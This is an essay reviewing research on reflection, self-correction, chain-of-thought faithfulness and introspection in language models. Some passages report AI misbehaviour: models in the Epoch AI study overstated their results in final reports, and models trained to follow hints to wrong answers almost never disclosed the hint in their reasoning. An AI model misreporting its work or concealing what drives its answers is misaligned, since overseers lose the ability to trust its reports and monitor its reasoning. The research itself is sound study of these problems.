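Pre-training text contains people correcting themselves, and the checkpoints may have learned from them. That would still count as next-token prediction producing reflection, since the objective always works by learning from text. But it affects how much of the reflection is due to the objective rather than to examples in the data. A network might develop checking because it helps predict mathematics, or it might copy checking it has read. Essential AI's researchers were surprised to find so much explicit self-reflection after training on ordinary web text, and left open which texts are responsible.

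Text written by other models is a more serious problem. Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained Qwen models to generate some of the pre-training data for Qwen2.5. DeepSeek's developers have acknowledged that the web pages in their pre-training data included answers from OpenAI's models. A base model trained on such text may have picked up habits that another model first learned through reinforcement learning or human feedback. The base model still learned them by next-token prediction, but we can't conclude that human text would have been enough. The cleanest test would be to train models on text from before 2022, with and without the passages in which people correct themselves, and compare the results.

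### How often base models reflect unprompted

Small base models very rarely reflect without prompting. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition mathematics problems to the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reconsidered its reasoning in about 0.6 per cent of its answers. A version fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did so in almost all of its answers. The paper includes an example of the base model reflecting. In the eighth step of a problem about a number sequence, the model wrote that it would reconsider how the geometric and arithmetic parts fit together. Its final answer was 2, but the correct answer is 504.

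To test whether the base model could reflect more often, Zhu and colleagues gave it passages of the fine-tuned model's reasoning, cut off just before the first "wait", and had it continue them. The base model now reflected in 18.6 per cent of cases. Nothing in the passages told it to reflect, so it had learned to some extent where reflection belongs. But the passages were in the style of a reasoning model that constantly questions its own reasoning, and a good predictor would continue in that style.

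Zhu and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity just before a "wait" with its activity at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, where no reflection followed. In both models, the two groups formed separate clusters in a middle layer. Some difference was inevitable by the last layer, where the network must be about to output "wait" in one case and something else in the other. It is more interesting that the difference already appears halfway through the network, and that adding or subtracting it made both models reflect more or less often. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model rely heavily on something it had learned in pre-training but rarely used. The fine-tuned model had learned from another model's reasoning, however, and had not gone through reinforcement learning itself.

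### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek based its claim on a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers applied reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but not for checking its work. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, its accuracy in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and its answers became much longer. In one answer, it stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and went back over its steps. The developers presented this as an example of behaviour that arises from reward alone.

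In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base mathematics problems to solve. It already produced reflections of this kind, including the word "aha", as did base models from the Qwen2.5 family. Reinforcement learning made the behaviour more frequent but did not introduce it.

Liu and colleagues also found that part of the growth in answer length could come from the training method, which divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the number of tokens in it. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, each token in a 100-token answer receives 0.01 of it, and each token in a 1,000-token answer receives only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers grew less and accuracy did not fall. Longer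 answers are thus poor evidence that a model has learned to think things over.

### Habits that help reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning builds on a model's existing habits, models that start with different habits should benefit from it to different degrees. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of about the same size on a number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 2, 5, 7 and 40 to make 49 (40 + 7 × 2 − 5). Qwen2.5-3B reached an accuracy of about 60 per cent, and Llama 3.2 3B reached about 30 per cent.

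Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that were not working, while Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues also looked for two other habits, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. After they fine-tuned Llama on a small number of examples that showed these habits, reinforcement learning worked about as well for Llama as for Qwen. It worked nearly as well when all the solutions in the examples were wrong but still showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless text did not help, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

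In a further experiment, they continued Llama's pre-training on mathematical text that they had selected and rewritten to contain more of these habits. Llama then improved under reinforcement learning much as Qwen had. The model learned the habits through next-token prediction, and reinforcement learning then built on them to improve its results. This is perhaps the best evidence on whether reflection appears in pre-training, because the experiment changed the pre-training text and observed the effect.

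Researchers at Essential AI suspect that a base model with more than a critical amount of reflection is likely to become a good reasoner with further training. No one has measured such a threshold in a large model. Tsilivis and colleagues found a definite threshold in their parity experiments, but reinforcement learning could raise a model above it even if the model started well below.

### Creating abilities or selecting them

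Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this line of thought further. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they argued that reinforcement learning does not give a model any reasoning ability that the base model lacks. Their measure is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

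$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern held for mathematics, programming and questions about images.

For example, a base model might solve one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. This can happen if, after reinforcement learning, it solves the first 95 per cent of the time but never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt would rise from 16 to 47.5 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model only one. Training would have made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of approaches it tries. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave the trained models' solutions a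 fairly high probability. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's reasoning could solve problems that their base models couldn't.

But guessing is more effective when $k$ is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. On this measure, the models trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead on some mathematics tests even with many attempts. Guessing cannot explain the programming results, however, because a program has to pass several tests.

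Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. *ProRL* (Nvidia, 2025) ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it made. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not a base model. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but not whether it can do so straight after pre-training.

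The difference between creating an ability and selecting an existing one is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raised the success rate of each step to 99 per cent, the model would solve this one 82 per cent of the time. This could correctly be called selection, because the base model could already do each step, or creation, because it would almost never have solved the whole problem. Pass@k at 256 attempts would show a new ability.

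The evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning selects reflective behaviour that pre-training has already produced. Several base models check their work and backtrack, though rarely and often without success, and reinforcement learning makes both behaviours common. It may still create higher-level skills, such as knowing when a check is worth the effort, but the experiments described so far did not test for that.

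### Gains that pre-training loss does not record

Much of a model's performance can come from training after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased the capabilities of his company's models and hardly changed their loss.

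*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates the size of this effect for open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open models' scores did overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). The result was similar whether he measured the base models' loss on code, web pages or other text. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of the leading closed models.

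Not all of that half is due to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, points out that developers increased reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and used more computation for each answer within the same few months. Capabilities accelerated at about that time on three of the group's four measures. The fourth showed no acceleration. It is based on unusual programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no other tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the training may be improving models' performance on particular kinds of work more than their reasoning in general.

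None of this settles the dispute that Yue and colleagues began. Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model succeeds in one attempt or a few, so scores would rise whether reinforcement learning created new abilities or made existing ones reliable.

### What falling loss says about reasoning

The figures OpenAI published in November 2026 cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss has fallen faster since early 2026, but the size of the speed-up depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll reports a range of four to ten times from the analysis by Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR later added that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

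Some of this change may have ordinary causes. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that two years of research took effect at once when it solved the problem. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and also raises a possible problem with the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a file is 250 tokens long under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 227.5. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 230 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well will have a loss of 0.99 per token. A change like this could hide real progress in the earlier years and make the recent fall look more abrupt, unless OpenAI corrected for it.

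General measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict and in how well they use a long output, and better use of long outputs can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of long outputs for some years, and more in prediction since early 2026. METR calls this a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison of GPT-4o and o3.

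Lower loss seems to go with better latent reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report that base models with lower loss reason better when they cannot write out their reasoning. This makes sense because the loss measures how well the network predicts each token in a single forward pass. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. But one can't tell from a loss figure which abilities a model will have. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

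Reflection is especially hard to detect this way. In the student's proof example, learning to follow a correction lowered the average loss by less than 0.0001 per token, even with generous assumptions. The drop from GPT-4 to OpenAI's models at 0.76 was about 0.15, more than a thousand times as large. OpenAI's test data are source code, which usually contains the repaired program but not the debugging. A base model's loss on such data would be almost the same whether it had become much better at finding mistakes in reasoning or had not improved at all.

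## Does written self-correction repair errors?

Reinforcement learning makes models check their work far more often than base models do, but the checks are useful only if they repair mistakes. The sceptic's fifth premise is that the checks cannot repair enough mistakes, because errors compound as a text gets longer.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun explained the argument in a March 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Every token has some probability of taking an answer out of "the set of reasonable answers". If this probability is $e$ for every token and the errors are independent, the chance that a text of $n$ tokens contains no error is

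$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has a 13 per cent chance of being flawless. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that the chance of a flawless text falls to one half after about $\ln 2 / e$ tokens, where $e$ is the error rate per token. That is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 per cent and 700 at 0.1 per cent, and reasoning models often write many thousands. LeCun still held this view in September 2025, when he told a seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports.

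The algebra is correct, so any weakness must lie in the assumptions. One assumption is that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption". His interviewer asked whether a model might return to the truth, since most statements in its training data are true. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to answer the questions most people ask, but that there are too many other possible prompts to cover.

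Some versions of the argument also assume only one acceptable continuation. Bachmann and Nagarajan state it for tasks with a single correct response, where any departure is an error. In ordinary text, a model that writes "hence n is even" instead of "so n is even" has made no mistake. LeCun's version avoids this problem by counting only the tokens that take the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. But such tokens are much rarer than departures from a reference text, so $e$ may be far below 1 per cent.

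In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues reject the assumption that errors are equally likely at every token. They cite research in which only about 9 per cent of tokens depended on distant context, and they argue that serious errors occur mainly at such key tokens. Even then, long texts become reliable only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Suppose that all the risk in the 200-token example falls on 18 key tokens, so that each has an 11 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance of a flawless text is then only 12 per cent. With 180 key tokens in a text of 2,000, it would be less than one in a billion. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the slower growth but did not measure it, and a constant share of 9 per cent would contradict it.

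The most important assumption is that a model never recovers from an error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, a paper from June 2026, still asserts that a model cannot roll back an early error. The model cannot delete a token, but it can write a later one that corrects the mistake. The student's proof has a wrong middle term and still ends correctly. According to a comment under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the probability of a wrong answer can rise and then fall again while a model reasons in writing.

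### What recovery changes

Suppose that at each step, a chain of reasoning that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and a chain that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. In the long run, equal numbers of chains leave the track and return to it. If $s$ is the share on track, then $se = (1-s)r$, so

$$s = \frac{r}{r+e}.$$

For $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, the share is about 0.91 whether the chain has 200 steps or 200,000. The text will still almost certainly contain an error somewhere, but recovery makes the final answer more likely to be correct, and the final answer is usually what matters.

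The share of chains on track depends on the ratio of $r$ to $e$. If recovery is as likely as error, half the chains are on track, and if it is a tenth as likely, 9 per cent are. So the premise could still be true in practice, and we can find out only by experiment. Most experiments measure how often a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one when it reviews its work, which is similar to $r$ but is not measured for each token.

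### Asking a model to look again

Early results were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review their answer and answer again, without outside feedback on whether they were right. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school word problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round.

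Other researchers had reported large gains from the same method. Huang and colleagues found that some of those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. With this help, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5 to 97.5 per cent. In another case, they found that the original instructions had left out requirements that the request for revision included. When they put all the requirements in the first request, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

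A model that revises its answers needs to repair more wrong ones than it spoils right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this exactly. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-A)R - AH,$$

which is positive only if $A < R/(R+H)$. This threshold has the same form as the long-run share of chains on track, with $H$ in place of $e$. On yes-or-no reading questions, for example, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4 per cent of its right ones. These rates give a threshold of about 87 per cent. The model started at 89 per cent, so revision made it slightly worse. At the same rates, a model that started at 50 per cent would have gained 15 points.

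A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot correct itself. In the 2023 experiment, only 9 of GPT-4's 200 answers were wrong, so revision could spoil many more answers than it could repair. Still, revision often lowers accuracy. In Zhang's tests of 29 open models, it did so in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school word problems and 9 of 26 on problems about cause and effect. More forceful requests to change the answer did more harm.

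Some of the apparent successes may not be corrections either. In Zhang's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the word problems rose from 17 to 43 per cent after revision. In Kurtulush's tests, the same model scored 14 per cent when it had to answer directly and 74 per cent when it could write out its reasoning. Its first answers in Zhang's experiment may have contained little reasoning, in which case the second round helped mainly by letting it write out more.

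Newer models do better when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro, again with no outside feedback. One task was to find values that make a long logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Revision removed an average of 66 per cent of the errors here. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35 to 65 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100. Models replaced a right answer with a wrong one on at most 2.1 per cent of the formulas, compared with up to 13 per cent of the questions on harder tests of reasoning and expert knowledge. Revision still raised the five models' pooled accuracy on every other test, but by less.

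In one set of reasoning tasks, revision helped more on tasks that were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). In a game of giving one-word clues, which has no clear right answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 per cent of turns and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote over several independent attempts. This comparison matters because in 2023, when GPT-3.5 wrote nine answers to each word problem, a majority vote was correct on 88.2 per cent of problems and a debate between copies of the model on 83.0 per cent.

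A correction can fail for several reasons. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built from rebus puzzles, treats noticing an error, finding a better answer and adopting that answer as separate steps. Earlier research that it cites shows that models correct more errors when told where the error is, so part of the difficulty is finding it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. The mistakes that a strong model still makes may be harder to recognise.

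### How often does reflection change an answer?

These experiments force a model to reconsider, but reasoning models also reconsider unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined whether this makes a difference. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every point where a chain reached a possible answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

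More than 90 per cent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17 to 48 per cent of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers were already right. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 80.9 per cent when a detector stopped it at about its first answer, and 84.7 per cent when it finished its reasoning. Continuing reduced errors by about a fifth. The definition of reflection also excludes corrections a model makes before its first answer. The student's proof would count as having no reflection, because the student repairs the algebra before reaching a result.

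Experiments on training give stronger evidence that written reflection rarely repairs errors. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on chains of thought with different amounts of reflection. Models trained on the most reflection were about 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the least, but nearly all of the gain was in their first answers. Training on successful corrections had little effect on the ability to correct. Llama 3.1 8B followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.3 per cent of the time when every training example contained a successful correction, and 5.0 per cent of the time when none did. Reinforcement learning also improved mainly the first answers, raising their accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points in two models while increasing the contribution of later reflection by 0.3 points or less.

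Zhu and colleagues found a compatible result when they adjusted the direction in a network's internal activity that they had linked to reflection. Strengthening it raised accuracy by up to 12 per cent. When they weakened it, answers became more than 32 per cent shorter with no significant loss of accuracy, so the models evidently didn't need many of their checks.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

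Recovery is harder if one error makes the next more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which every earlier error adds to the current error rate. If the rate starts at $q$ and the strength of the effect is $c$, the rate at step $t$ is about $q(1+c)^{t-1}$. If both are 1 per cent, the rate would reach 2.7 per cent by step 100. The paper does not fit these numbers to data.

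Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the idea with a task that requires no planning. They gave the model a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn, they named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and the total is 40, the model should reply 57. Nearly all the models made the first addition almost perfectly. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested over many turns, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

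To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then checked whether the model added correctly to the running total at turn 100, whether or not that total was right. The more errors the earlier replies contained, the more mistakes the model made. Larger models handled long histories better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

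Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training causes this. A text that already contains many wrong sums is likely to contain more, so a good predictor should expect them. The same incentive favoured continuing the student's proof from the wrong line. But here the model is supposed to do the sum correctly, and predicting what a careless person would write leads to errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each reply. They were just as accurate when every earlier reply was wrong. However, their reasoning did not refer to the earlier replies, so they seem to have ignored the errors rather than corrected them. Deleting the earlier turns similarly helped models without written reasoning, but asking those models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites related research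 in which models that went wrong during a conversation did not recover.

Written reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could make in a single reply. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could make no more than six. With it, GPT-5 could make 2,176 and still get the total right at least 80 per cent of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. To do this without correcting itself, GPT-5 would have to make only about one error per 10,000 additions. Whether it made that few errors or repaired some of them, compounding errors did not prevent it from completing a long calculation accurately.

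Models still do worse on longer sequences when the tasks are harder. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which each event must cause the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 stages as it did on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a coding tool.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known argument that reasoning models fail on long problems. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and other models puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

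On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or outperformed reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason.

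Sinha and colleagues reply that the models knew the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake, and that they failed at execution. Simple arithmetic supports this. A model that makes 99.9 per cent of moves correctly and never recovers from a wrong one would solve the Tower of Hanoi 77 per cent of the time with 8 discs, 36 per cent with 10 and 2 per cent with 12. Its accuracy would seem to collapse, even though it would be equally good at every move.

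*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that such slips occur because attention may not pick out exactly the right token when a text contains many similar ones. A formula based on this idea matched the observed error rates in several tasks, including some where the model was given the algorithm.

Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the test. One puzzle is to ferry pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted every answer as a failure. Writing out a long Tower of Hanoi solution can also exceed a model's output token limit. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that generates the moves, models could write one.

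These replies do not explain all of the results. The token limit cannot explain why models wrote less while still far below it, and length alone cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi with 31 moves but failed a solvable river puzzle with 11. It had probably seen many more Tower of Hanoi solutions in training. The Apple results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable and depended on familiar methods, but they don't show that written reasoning is an illusion.

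### Long proofs and research reports

A long proof is a severe test of the compounding argument because one false step can ruin the proof. By late 2026, models had passed this test repeatedly, including with the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. On 2 December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about objects in number theory called class groups. A team of AI agents produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

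Checking each step by computer can make long proofs feasible for a model that sometimes makes mistakes. With no way to recover from errors, a model that gets each step wrong 1 per cent of the time has about a $10^{-44}$ chance of completing a 10,000-step proof. If a program can check each step and the model can retry the ones that fail, it needs only about 10,100 attempts in total. This calculation is simplified, because a valid step in a real proof may not help to complete it, but Miranda makes the same general point. It is more useful to compare autoregressive models with and without a checker than to compare them with some other design.

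So the proofs show that token-by-token generation can produce long, correct reasoning. They are weaker evidence of self-correction, because a proof checker gives the model the outside feedback that models did not get in the 2023 experiments. However, the model still has to work out why a step failed and find a better one.

Results are worse when no such check is available. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their final reports, despite having plenty of opportunity to re-examine their evidence.

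### Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

The evidence so far concerns whether answers improve. However, a model might write a plausible justification for an answer it reached in some other way, in which case we would learn little from a written correction about how the model reasons. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the answer.

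One way to test this is to add a hint to the prompt and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way. In one test, the correct answer to every example question was option A, and the models then chose A more often on new questions. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the hint.

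In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow such hints on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

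These experiments show that a chain of thought can omit a decisive influence, but not whether the steps it does contain affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it, then having the model give its answer. The effect of the reasoning varied widely by task. It changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three of eight multiple-choice tests, which mostly covered school science, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems.

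The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that we should not read these texts as thought. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he and his colleagues point out that training usually rewards the final answer, so nothing forces the steps before it to mean what they appear to mean. A related experiment, *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm. Even models trained only on correct examples sometimes wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. Other models, trained on searches that belonged to different mazes, found correct paths about as often, and more often on some unfamiliar mazes.

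The experiment shows that intermediate text can improve answers without describing a valid route to them. The finding that reflective training examples mainly improve first answers is consistent with this. But small models trained on one kind of maze may not be representative, and the text's content did seem to matter in Essential AI's experiments with base models.

A chain of thought can also be necessary for an answer without fully explaining how the model reached it. Suppose a model adds twelve numbers and writes down each partial total. If a researcher changes one total from 47 to 57 and the final answer rises by 10, the model was using what it wrote. But the text doesn't show how the model performed each addition or why it chose this method. The large gains that Kurtulush found on mathematics problems likewise suggest that models use the written steps to reach their answers there. On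 general knowledge questions, where the steps added almost nothing, the text could easily be a justification after the fact.

METR's experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) also support this distinction. They replaced the simple hints with clues that a model could use only after several steps of work, and the models nearly always wrote those steps down. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything, but it cannot so easily omit a calculation that it needs the text to perform.

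Self-correction requires a more specific test, because a model that writes "wait" and then finds the right answer may have just started again. *AhaPro* stops a model's reasoning where a conflict has appeared, then has the model continue with or without its earlier reasoning. The benchmark separately varies whether the model gets the support of an independent search for other answers. If the model does equally well without its earlier reasoning, it has solved the puzzle afresh. The definition of reflection requires a model to use its own reasoning to improve its answer, so the earlier text has to make a difference.

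## Can a model report on its own internal states?

A model can check its chain of thought by rereading it, but the internal activity that produced the words never appears in the text it reads. Language models still describe that activity fluently, giving detailed first-person answers when someone asks how sure they are or what they were thinking about.

A model's answers about its internal states are weak evidence of what those states are. People often write about their own thoughts, and a network trained to predict human text learns to write the same way, whether or not the description fits the network. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, remarks that the training data give models "a playbook" for acting as if they introspect. In post-training, developers show the model good answers and rank its responses, but *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points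 out that nobody compares the model's statements about itself with its internal states. A model may therefore correctly call itself a transformer, because developers trained it to, and still misdescribe how it does arithmetic.

### What an introspective report requires

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, requires a model's report on its internal state to be accurate and caused by that state. The state must also influence the report inside the network, rather than through the model's own output. Suppose a researcher pushes a model towards talking about cats, and after three sentences about cats it writes that it seems preoccupied with them. The model could have inferred this from those sentences, as any reader could.

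Lindsey also requires the model to have an internal representation of the fact that it is in the state it reports, which he calls a metacognitive representation. Suppose that stimulating a network makes it likely to output the word "love", and someone asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and continue with "love" because that word has become probable. The report is accurate and the state caused it, but the model did not represent being in that state before it produced the word. This condition is harder to test than the others, and Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a representation.

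The information must also be missing from the prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models were given sentences with labels computed from the models' own internal activity, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. The models may have succeeded without access to their internal states. A simple classifier given only the word vectors entering the first layer predicted one set of labels at least as well. For another set, Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always predicting the more common label.

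### Concept injection

Lindsey's method avoids this problem by changing the internal state while the text stays the same. To obtain a vector for a concept such as bread, he gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activity $a$ in one layer just before the model replies. He then subtracts the average activity for the same request with other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar a_{\text{other words}}.$$

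The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common. Adding the result to the network's activity $h$ in that layer, with a strength $\alpha$, gives

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}.$$

Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Control trials use the same text without an injection. A trial counts as a success only if the answer is coherent, claims a detection before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own words.

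Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with a well-chosen layer and strength. None of the released Claude models produced a false positive in 100 control trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the network.

Most trials still failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. The vector had influenced the output, but the model didn't report the injection. Stronger injections made the model write about the concept as if it were real, or produce nonsense.

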